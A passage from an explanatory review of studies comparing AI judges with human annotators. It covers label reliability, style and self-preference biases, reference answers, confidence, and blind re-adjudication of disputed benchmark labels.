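A later round of experiments supports that explanation. It drew on the same pool of crowdworkers, many of whom had by then practiced on this task or similar ones from other teams. Their individual accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which cut the judge's lead over a single crowdworker from 12.6 points to 5.

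Showing the evidence to more practiced crowdworkers no longer gave a statistically significant benefit. Combining the judge's labels with the crowdworkers' majority vote gave 90.3% accuracy when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw search results and quotes. On the low-confidence sentences, showing the full output with the judge's confidence lowered individual crowdworkers' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

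This is probably because experienced crowdworkers could already find the evidence themselves, so the judge's quotes saved them some searching but added little information, while its mistaken verdicts could still mislead them.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of practice, though, because the better crowdworkers may have been more likely to return, and people may also have slowed down. Crowdworkers averaged 13 sentences an hour in this round, about half the original rate, although that average includes three groups who had AI output to read. Whatever the cause, there was a large difference between people from the same pool, which the phrase "AI beats crowdworkers" obscures.

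### How reliable are the golden labels?

Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the golden labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate. Each sentence was labeled by three people with more training than the crowdworkers. Still, the judge lost credit whenever it found an error that these raters had missed.

This matters most for the low-confidence sentences. The crowdworkers' majority was right on about 30 more of these 280 sentences than the judge was. Reversing the golden label on a sentence where they disagreed makes one side wrong and the other right, which changes the difference by two. If about 15 of those labels were wrong in the crowdworkers' favor and none were wrong in the judge's, the crowdworkers' advantage would disappear.

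That many errors isn't implausible, because sentences that are hard for an AI judge may be hard for trained raters too. The judge's 7-point lead over the majority vote on the whole set is less vulnerable to such errors. Erasing it would take about 68 golden labels that wrongly favored the judge, and it isn't obvious why human raters would make so many errors in that direction. One possible reason is that the judge learned from people trained in fact-checking, so it may have applied the raters' rules more consistently than crowdworkers who had only a short tutorial.

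Even experts can be unreliable at checking claims. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check AI-written reports on research questions that the students had proposed in their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 that they knew to be true or false, 120 of which contained planted errors. The students judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, so the students must have accepted many false claims.

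The students then reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of increasingly strong AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. No group rechecked the claims without AI help, so part of the improvement may have come from checking a second time. Unlike Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers, the students had recorded their own verdict before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them resist bad advice. They kept a correct verdict when the AI was wrong on 13.3% of the hidden claims, and switched from a correct verdict to the AI's wrong one on only 2.8%.

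Expert labels are also unreliable in some datasets. Huang and colleagues' AI checker disagreed with the labels on 90 of 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers checked by experts. The researchers set aside 14 of the 90 that contained nothing to verify and gave 30 of the other 76 to new experts, who saw neither the original label nor the AI's verdict. The new experts agreed with the AI on 28 and with the original label on 2. But they could use language models as well as search engines, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the AI.

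The human labels held up better in SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence attached. The AI checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the attached evidence didn't support the label. For example, SciFact labeled as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer, but the attached study had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. In the other 17 cases, experts compared the two sides' evidence blind. They sided with the label in 6 and the AI in 4, and couldn't decide on 7.

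Some disputes are about the rules for labeling claims rather than the facts. Jain and colleagues counted a crowdworker's answer of "unsupported" or "disputed" as "inaccurate". In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) told experts checking claims in AI-written news responses to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Ambiguous claims counted as true. If nobody can confirm or refute a chatbot's claim, a careful checker would reject it under the first rule and accept it under the second.

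### From single claims to whole responses

These studies check single sentences or claims, not preferences between whole responses. The ChatGPT biographies in Min and colleagues' study averaged about eight sentences. If errors were independent, a judge with 87.7% accuracy would check all eight sentences correctly in 35% of such responses, and a crowdworker with 75.1% accuracy would do so in 10%. Either could make some errors and still choose the more accurate of two responses, but one error can change the choice when the responses are similarly accurate.

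Even when each fact in a response is checked correctly, the verdicts still have to be combined into a score. Min and colleagues use the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, weighting each fact equally. A response with 5 facts, all supported, therefore beats one with 18 supported facts out of 20. A user might reasonably prefer the second, which contains more than three times as much correct information, unless one of its two errors concerns something important, such as the dose of a medicine.

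The measure also tends to favor short responses. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, the share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment had the opposite bias, preferring long answers full of errors to short correct ones. A judge that counts errors and an annotator who likes detail could therefore prefer different responses even if they agreed on every fact.

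Wei and colleagues proposed a score that rewards both accuracy and completeness, but someone still has to decide how much detail a user wants. In the Berlin Wall example, a search would settle the year but not how heavily to weigh the mistake against Response B's better explanation.

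## Experiments on the errors AI judges miss

On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI judge was least confident, a majority vote of crowdworkers was right more often than the judge. Other experiments help explain how a careful person can be right when an AI judge is wrong. The judge may be unable to answer the question itself, may choose a worse response because it is better written, may favor text like its own, or may treat one acceptable answer as the only one.

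### Questions the judge can't answer

Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined this relationship on individual questions and also varied the information given to the judge.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, spending about an hour on each question and its reference answer. In one of them, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to show the effect on her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years and charges nine months of it to 2023, which comes to $7,875. Since she has paid only $3,000, she records the other $4,875 as owed. The arithmetic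 is easy, but a judge has to know that the standard allows this simple treatment for low-value items.

The team added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and the team corrected the 15 that were wrong or contained invalid reasoning.

Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. For the finance questions, the annotators were the same professionals. They had the reference answer, could consult anything except a chatbot, and had to mark a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict and built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

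Five of the six models then served as judges. Each pair came with no reference answer, the judge's own answer, or the human-written answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the annotators and three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
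| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

A kappa of 0.30 would mean that GPT-4o was right on 65% of pairs, and 0.83 that it was right on about 92%, if it never called a tie and the correct response came first half the time. GPT-4o was therefore a poor judge on questions it had failed, unless it was given the correct answer.

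Having the judge write its own answer first helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' math experiment. In these results, it helped all three judges on questions they could answer correctly. On the other questions, it didn't help Phi 4 and, if anything, made GPT-4o worse, because the judge was comparing both responses with a wrong answer.

References written by a model can also help judges. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the team compared the human-written references with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct. Across all five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with the confirmed GPT-4o answers and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reference being correct. When the team edited plausible mistakes into the human references, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the result with no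 reference. Judges sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but not often enough to prevent the drop.

The annotators in this experiment were professionals who could see a reference answer. A crowdworker asked about IFRS 16 might do no better than GPT-4o, so the experiment supports siding with a human label only if the annotator knew or looked up the answer. The figures for human references may also slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because judge and annotators worked from the same reference and would tend to agree even where it was wrong.

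All the judges Krumdick and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can answer more questions, so there are fewer they are likely to judge badly, but the data can't show whether they have become better at judging the questions they still fail. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They sorted 4,850 items from three benchmarks by how many of 13 AI judges got each one wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't one of the 13, was right on 99.7% of the items that all 13 got right, but on only 9.6% of the 311 that at least ten got wrong.

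This could mean that even the strongest judges make the same mistakes as the others on the hardest items, or that the labels on those items are wrong. Li and colleagues consider many of those labels questionable. When nearly every AI judge disagrees with a human label, a developer therefore can't settle the dispute by asking a stronger judge and needs someone to check the item.

### Worse responses that look better

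A judge that could answer the question may still choose badly if the worse response is better written. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test of this called LLMBar. It has 419 response pairs in which one response follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. The team took 100 of them from existing preference data, after heavy editing, and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge. They made the largest group of misleading pairs as follows:

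1. Take an instruction and find another in the same dataset that is similar but asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction.
3. Pair this with an answer to the similar instruction from a stronger model or a person.
4. Show the pair to four judges running on ChatGPT, in both orders, and drop it if most of the eight verdicts are right.
5. Check by hand that one response is objectively better, and edit or discard the pair if not.

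In an invented example, a user asks for vegetables rich in iron. The weak model gives a clumsy but correct list, and the other response is a well-organized guide to fruit rich in iron.

Two members of the research team who hadn't built the pairs judged 80 of them and agreed on 94%, so their average accuracy was at most 97%. They also knew what the test was for, and a hurried annotator might well choose the fruit.

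GPT-4, the best judge at the time, chose the right response in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Adding rules to the prompt, such as one to prioritize following the instruction, raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. Asking GPT-4 to reason first, with the same rules, gave only 76.6%, because the reasoning often pushed it further towards the polished response. The best combination of prompts reached 82.8%. Judges running on ChatGPT scored at or below chance, partly because the team had kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong.

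Reward models also showed the preference for polish. Zeng and colleagues tested two from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from feedback. The one trained on human labels chose the right response in 38.0% of the misleading pairs, and the one trained on AI labels in 31.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the second model, because the judges that filtered the pairs also came from AlpacaFarm. But the first result shows that training a reward model on human labels doesn't prevent this error.

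RM-Bench, a newer test, separates style from content more cleanly. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, each written in three styles, so researchers can pair a plain correct response with an elaborate incorrect one, or the reverse. Li and colleagues ran three judges on 500 of these prompts, using all nine style combinations and showing each pair in both orders.

GPT-6 Astra was right in 91.8% of comparisons when the two responses had the same style and 90.1% when the wrong one was more elaborate, a drop of less than two points. It failed almost as often when the styles matched because the wrong responses contain subtle mistakes. Some of these failures may be errors in the labels, since Li and colleagues' blind review didn't cover RM-Bench.

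Cheaper judges haven't improved as much. JEV, which returns a verdict without reasoning, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 70.6% when the wrong response was more elaborate. On the LLMBar pairs made from similar instructions, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 18.2 points, although the two did equally well on the ordinary pairs. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments and GPT-6 Astra about $12, so a developer labeling millions of pairs has a reason to choose JEV even though it still has the weakness of older judges.

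A judge's bias toward elaborate responses can be hard to detect, because it raises the judge's accuracy when the better response is also the more elaborate one. On RM-Bench's chat prompts, JEV beat GPT-6 Astra by 10.1 points when the correct response was more elaborate and trailed it by 9.1 points when the incorrect response was. A developer who tested both judges only on pairs where the correct response was more elaborate would choose JEV and miss this weakness.

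Neither LLMBar nor RM-Bench shows how ordinary annotators would have done on the same pairs. Length easily swayed the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study, so an AI judge's bias toward style is a reason to trust an annotator who read both responses closely, but not annotators in general.

### Favoring its own answers

In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, the judges that scored below chance on competition programs may have been favoring code like their own. Such a bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often are better than the alternatives, so a judge that prefers its own answer 80% of the time may be right to do so.

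Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used answer keys and program tests to separate the two cases. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, a judge's preference for its own answer was either deserved or harmful. The team defined the harmful rate as

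The measure is the fraction of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer, counting only pairs where its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such pairs on math, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Yet its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that it recognized the other model's correct answer in at most 14% of the pairs where its own was wrong. To see how both can be true, suppose hypothetically that the judge's answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it prefers that answer in 940 of them. In the other 40 pairs its answer is wrong, but it still prefers it in 34. Then its own answer is correct in 97% of the cases where it prefers it (940 of 974), even though it prefers its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong (34 of 40).

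Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, although they made fewer mistakes. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who is right when the judge prefers its own answer and a person who has checked the problem disagrees.

But does the judge prefer a wrong answer because it wrote it? If a model gets a problem wrong, it might accept a wrong answer to that problem from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the control that tests this. They replaced the judge's worse response with another model's worse response to the same prompt and kept the better response the same. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

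self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse response) − P(judge picks another model's worse response).

They reran experiments from four earlier papers with this control. The table shows some of the results, and its second column of percentages was calculated by subtraction. QuALITY is a reading test with an answer key, and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge | Test | Picks its own worse response | Picks another model's | Difference |
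|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |

The first two judges were more likely to fall for other models' mistakes than for their own. Their errors had looked like self-preference only because nobody had made the comparison. The other three did favor themselves, by less than the raw figures suggested. Over all the experiments, about half of the effects remained statistically significant. (The abstract and introduction of the paper give conflicting accounts of how much of the total effect the control removes.)

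The largest differences in the table come from AlpacaEval, where a majority of three other AI models decided which response was worse. If those models have particular preferences, some of the apparent self-preference could be legitimate disagreement with them. The QuALITY results are more trustworthy in this respect, and their one positive effect is modest.

Even a positive difference doesn't show that the judge recognizes its own writing. The flaws that led a model to make a mistake may also lead it to accept that mistake more readily than someone else's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) argues that recognition plays a part. Models that were better at identifying their own text favored it more strongly, and the researchers trained models to recognize their own text to test whether the link was causal. But the paper studied judgments of quality that have no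 answer key.

The right remedy depends on why the judge missed the error. If the judge favors text it recognizes as its own, a judge from another company should help. If it can't answer the question correctly, a judge of similar ability from another company may fail on the same question, so the developer needs a better model or a correct reference answer.

The evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before the verdict, and fell furthest with long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found only limited evidence that it reduced the bias. These results are compatible because reasoning may help a judge spot a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, which would lower Chen and colleagues' harmful rate without making the judge fairer to other models.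 The long-reasoning judges were also different models from the rest, so their training may explain part of the improvement.

Correct references seem to help more reliably. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when they had written the answers themselves. This happened whatever reference they had, but a human-written reference narrowed the gap. These experiments used judges from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how strongly newer models such as GPT-6 Astra favor their own mistakes.

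### Valid answers that differ from the reference

A reference can also mislead a judge if the prompt has more than one acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had to find the incorrect sentences in news summaries without seeing the articles. It wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences with no reference, and 85% with a good human-written summary as its reference. Any short summary leaves out most of the article, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference, and the judge treated that absence as an error.

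On questions with one correct answer, a judge given the reference answer wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct responses. The correct responses in this test repeated the reference, so the judge could pass them by matching the words, which makes the low error rate less impressive.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often valid answers differ from the answer key even when the question's writer intended only one answer. Native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities. In one German riddle, the solver has to name "the German 9/11". This means reading the date in the German order, as 9 November, the day the Berlin Wall fell, and recalling that Germans call it the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") would also be right but wouldn't match the key exactly.

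Native speakers labeled 68,067 different answers from language models. Exact matching had missed enough valid answers to change the ranking of the models. After validating AI judges against human labels, the team used them for most of the remaining answers and left unresolved cases out of the accuracy figures.

An AI judge should do better than exact matching because it can recognize a paraphrase. But when it doesn't know the culture, it can rely on little besides the reference answer. The best model solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those from the Lumasaba and Mongondow communities. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap with communities whose languages have plenty of training text, so the models probably lacked cultural knowledge as well as knowledge of the language. If a native speaker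 and the judge disagree about an unfamiliar answer to one of these riddles, the native speaker's label deserves more weight.

Strong judges rarely reject a correct answer when it is plainly worded and they have the evidence. On short factual answers from HaluEval, a collection of correct and false responses, GPT-6 Astra accepted 97.1% of those labeled correct and JEV accepted 94.4%. These correct answers were the dataset's own, so the test doesn't cover how the judges treat a valid answer that differs from the dataset's.

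Human-made labels can have the same fault. Li and colleagues presented 40 HaluEval questions first as multiple choice and then with free-form responses. The judge, JEV, agreed with the labels 100% of the time in the first format and 92.5% in the second, partly because the labels counted as false some equivalent answers that JEV had correctly accepted.

### High confidence on prose without a reference

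Developers could cope with many of these errors if the judge's confidence revealed them, as it often did with Jain and colleagues' factual sentences. Confidence is a poorer guide when style misleads the judge. On RM-Bench, JEV was wrong in 1.5% of its high-confidence verdicts when the correct response was more elaborate, and in 7.9% when the wrong one was. (High confidence here means a probability of at least 0.9.)

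When judges had no source document to check a text against, their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether texts from HaluEval contained false or unsupported claims. For 400 summaries, the judges could see the original document. For 200 general responses, they saw only the text. Human annotators had labeled half of those 200 as containing such claims, so guessing would match 50% of the labels.

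| Judge | Agreement on summaries with the document | Agreement on responses without a reference | Average confidence without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69.8% | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 56.0% | 0.96 |

With 200 responses, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so none of the three was clearly better than guessing. Their confidence didn't indicate which verdicts were wrong either. When one of JEV's errors was compared with one of its correct verdicts, both chosen at random, JEV's confidence was lower for the error 49.8% of the time, about the same as chance. A rule that sends low-confidence items to people would therefore have picked items almost at random.

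These figures measure agreement with human labels, which may also be wrong. In another part of HaluEval, a reviewer who didn't know the labels or the verdicts examined 26 answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them. But label errors alone probably can't explain the result on prose. If the labels were 80% accurate and the errors independent, GPT-5.4's 56% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 60%, still far below its stated confidence of 96%.

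Li and colleagues didn't run GPT-6 Astra, the strongest judge, on this test, and it might do better. The judges also assessed one response at a time, and comparing two might be easier. But many preference datasets, like this test, consist of ordinary prose with no source attached. Until someone has tested a judge on such prose against checked labels, its high confidence is no reason to overrule an annotator who looked up the claims.

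## Disputed labels annotated a second time

Many responses have no answer key or source to check them against, but researchers can still ask someone to review a disputed label. Reviewers have to work out an answer alone if they see neither label, but they may adopt the AI judge's verdict without checking it if they have just read its reasoning.

### Annotators who read GPT-4's argument

Zheng and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2023. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time when both picked a winner, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 matches human preferences about as well as people match one another.

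This comparison slightly understates how well people do, as the researchers acknowledge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would have matched a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, so GPT-4 was about five points below the highest possible score.

GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when the two chatbots were far apart in quality, but 70% of the time when the chatbots were similar and the better answer was harder to identify.

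The research team also voted. On the opening questions, its members agreed with GPT-4 92% of the time and with the other participants 83% of the time, but on the follow-up questions the rates were nearly equal (88% and 86%). The team had written GPT-4's instructions, so its members may have weighed the answers much as GPT-4 did.

Whenever a participant's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the participant GPT-4's written judgment, pointed out the disagreement, and asked whether the judgment was reasonable. Participants could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their choice, or call it reasonable and change their choice. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

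Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. This is plausible in the example they show, where a user asks for four headlines about the ethical dilemmas of bio-energy. GPT-4 points out that only one of the responses mentions ethics, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

But the procedure encouraged participants to defer to GPT-4. They saw an argument against their choice and none in its favor, and two of the three buttons described that argument as reasonable. Accepting it also took less effort than rereading both conversations. Nobody saw an equally fluent argument for a response known to be worse, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people changed their minds because GPT-4 was right. In a study by Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers did much worse when they saw the full output of an AI judge whose verdict was wrong.

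The annotators probably also felt some opposing pressure to keep their first choice, because people don't like to admit a mistake. Taken at face value, the result favors the annotators, who kept their choice in about two thirds of the disputes.

These figures are a poor guide to disputes about current chatbots, because the judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and some of the answers came from models as weak as LLaMA-13B.

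### Adjudicators who saw all the labels

Disputed labels can be given to a new annotator, who has no earlier choice to defend. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports two findings from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum and colleagues, 2025): language models can detect probable errors in a benchmark's labels, and having people annotate again can substantially change the results.

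Atasoy and colleagues did something similar with two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, whose labels record whether each summary contains anything its source article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary and had to either quote an unsupported phrase and explain the problem, or report that there was none. At least one model disagreed with the label on 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval.

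Two members of the research team judged all 41 disputes from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. They worked separately but could see the original label, each model's explanation and any phrase it quoted. This table combines the two datasets.

| Models that disagreed with the label | Their verdict | Disputes | Adjudicators sided with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Unsupported content | 44 | 43 |
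| Both | Nothing unsupported | 40 | 27 |
| Only one | Unsupported content | 34 | 29 |
| Only one | Nothing unsupported | 23 | 1 |

When both models' judgments differed from the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models on 70 of 84 summaries (71% in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval). When only one model's judgment differed, they agreed with that model on 30 of 57.

The kind of verdict mattered at least as much as the number of models. Adjudicators accepted 92% of the claims that a summary contained something unsupported, but only 44% of the claims that everything in it was supported. An adjudicator can easily confirm that a quoted phrase is missing from the article, but a model that reports no problem provides no such phrase to check.

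This also explains an apparent difference between the models. When Gemini alone disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with it on 26 of 35 summaries, compared with 4 of 22 for GPT-5 Mini. But Gemini had usually found a problem in these cases, whereas GPT-5 Mini had usually found none. The adjudicators agreed with GPT-5 Mini in all three cases where it alone found a problem. So these figures aren't a reason for a developer to trust Gemini more.

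The adjudicators may have accepted so many of the errors the models flagged because those errors were real. Reading the explanation before the summary may also have influenced their decisions. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but without a blind comparison group, there is no way to separate the two effects.

The procedure for settling disagreements between the adjudicators also favored the models in some cases. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority among their two labels, the two models' labels and the original. When both models opposed the original label, their choice therefore won by three votes to two. The adjudicators initially disagreed on 22 of the 141 summaries, so this rule decided at most 22 cases.

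Some of these disputes were about definitions. SummEval's three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the dataset counts a summary as faithful only if all three gave it a 5. A single 4 therefore made a summary count as unfaithful, and the models and adjudicators, who had no such rule, could reject that label. The study is good evidence that language models can find mistakes in carefully made labels, but the adjudicators' acceptance rates may be higher than blind readers' would have been.

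### A fresh assessment of citations

A second annotation is more independent when the annotators don't see the models' explanations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for AI-written answers that cite web passages. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, organizes yearly tests of search systems. GPT-4o and assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology each judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all.

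On 22 topics, the assessors labeled 6,742 sentences from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of them. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own and agreed with it on 72% of 4,165 sentences. Deference to GPT-4o probably explains part of the increase, although the topics also differed.

The team then drew 15 disputes at random from each topic and gave 537 of them to an independent assessor, who judged them from scratch.

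| How the original assessor worked | Matched the original assessor | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 11% |

The identity a − h = d(s_J − s_H) converts these figures into differences in accuracy, measured against the independent assessor's labels. When the original assessors worked from scratch, they disagreed with GPT-4o on 44% of sentences, so GPT-4o was about 9 points more accurate (0.44 × 0.20). When they saw its label first, they disagreed on 28%, so it was about 4 points more accurate (0.28 × 0.15). Sampling error could move either difference by about 4 points, so the smaller one is doubtful.

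In the second row, the original assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it. Even so, the independent assessor sided with GPT-4o more often than with them. An annotator's decision to overrule an AI judge is therefore not strong evidence that the judge was wrong, at least on this task.

Thakur and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. In one case, the original assessor marked a sentence as unsupported when it said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the cited passage gave those ages. The assessors often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as giving partial credit to a passage that was on the right subject but didn't support any of the sentence.

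The result depends on a single independent assessor, who was unusually generous and marked 50% of the disputed sentences as fully supported. The original assessors' most common label was "no support" (47%), and GPT-4o marked about half as partly supported. If the three had different standards for support, the independent assessor may have agreed with GPT-4o because both were more lenient than the original assessors. A stricter assessor might have agreed with the original labels.

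Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is also a much narrower task than deciding which of two responses is better. Annotators have everything they need on the screen and don't have to weigh helpfulness, tone or length. The study shows that trained people can lose most of their disputes with an AI judge on a tedious reading task, and some preference labels depend on that kind of reading. The result may not hold for other disputes, such as which explanation suits a child.

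### Blind adjudication on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues hid the competing labels more carefully. They started with 990 items from three benchmarks: 400 response pairs from RewardBench (which covers chat, safety and reasoning), 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and 240 answers from HaluEval that a judge had to check against supplied evidence. They then adjudicated all 163 items on which at least one of the two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, disagreed with the benchmark's label, and 20 on which both agreed with it.

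The procedure had three steps:

1. A member of the team judged all 183 items, without seeing the benchmark labels, the judges' verdicts or which items were in dispute. For response pairs, a program also shuffled the order. The annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not a language model.
2. Claude Fable 5.1 judged the same items under the same conditions. The plan had been to use a second person.
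3. One of the paper's authors decided the 39 items on which the annotator and Claude differed. This author knew the overall results so far but not the labels or verdicts for individual items.

In the table, "undecided" means that both responses were acceptable, neither was, or the adjudicator couldn't tell. Some single-judge rows come from combining the paper's totals, which give only a range of possible values for RewardBench.

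| Benchmark | Who disagreed with the label | Items | Label right | Judge right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Both judges | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| HaluEval | Only GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| HaluEval | Only JEV | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| RewardBench | Both judges | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| RewardBench | Only GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 0–5 | 2–7 | 5 |
| RewardBench | Only JEV | 17 | 10–15 | 0–5 | 2 |
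| JudgeBench | Both judges | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| JudgeBench | Only GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| JudgeBench | Only JEV | 60 | 56 | 0 | 4 |

On HaluEval, GPT-6 Astra was right in 28 of its 32 disputes with the label. Most of the wrong labels marked an answer as false when the evidence supported it. The adjudication changed 28 of the 240 labels, so about 12% were wrong even if every label that both judges accepted was right.

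JudgeBench's labels held up much better. JEV disagreed with 75 of them and was right once, while most of GPT-6 Astra's disputes had no clear winner. A weak judge that contradicts an answer key has almost certainly made a mistake, but when a strong judge does so, the question may be faulty or very hard to check.

RewardBench is the closest of the three to an ordinary preference dataset, and its results are the least clear. When both judges disagreed with the label, the adjudication favored the judges on 5 pairs and the label on 4, with 5 undecided. Across all 26 pairs where GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, the model was right on between 7 and 12, and the label was right on between 4 and 9.

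Agreement between two AI judges can look like stronger evidence against a label than it is. Across the three benchmarks, both judges opposed the label on 55 items, and adjudication favored the judges on 30 of them and the label on 9. But 24 of those 30 items came from HaluEval. On the other two benchmarks, adjudication favored the judges on 6 items and the label on 8, and left 15 undecided. Replacing every label that both judges rejected would have improved HaluEval but probably not JudgeBench.

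When GPT-6 Astra and JEV disagreed with each other, adjudication usually found that GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge, was right. Excluding undecided items, it beat JEV by 57 to 1 on JudgeBench, 17 to 5 on RewardBench and 8 to 2 on HaluEval. How often the human label is wrong when a judge disagrees with it therefore depends heavily on the judge.

This is stronger evidence than the studies in which adjudicators read the models' arguments, but it doesn't directly compare AI judges with human annotators. JudgeBench's labels come from answer keys and tests, RewardBench's have mixed origins, and HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and one meant to be false. A wrong label in these benchmarks isn't necessarily one a person chose after comparing the responses.

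The reliability of the second annotation also varied by dataset. The annotator and Claude reached the same decision on 93% of the HaluEval items and 84% of the JudgeBench pairs, but on only 58% of the RewardBench pairs (kappa 0.29), which are the most like real preference data. The low agreement on RewardBench fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that people often call a judgment reasonable and still prefer the other response.

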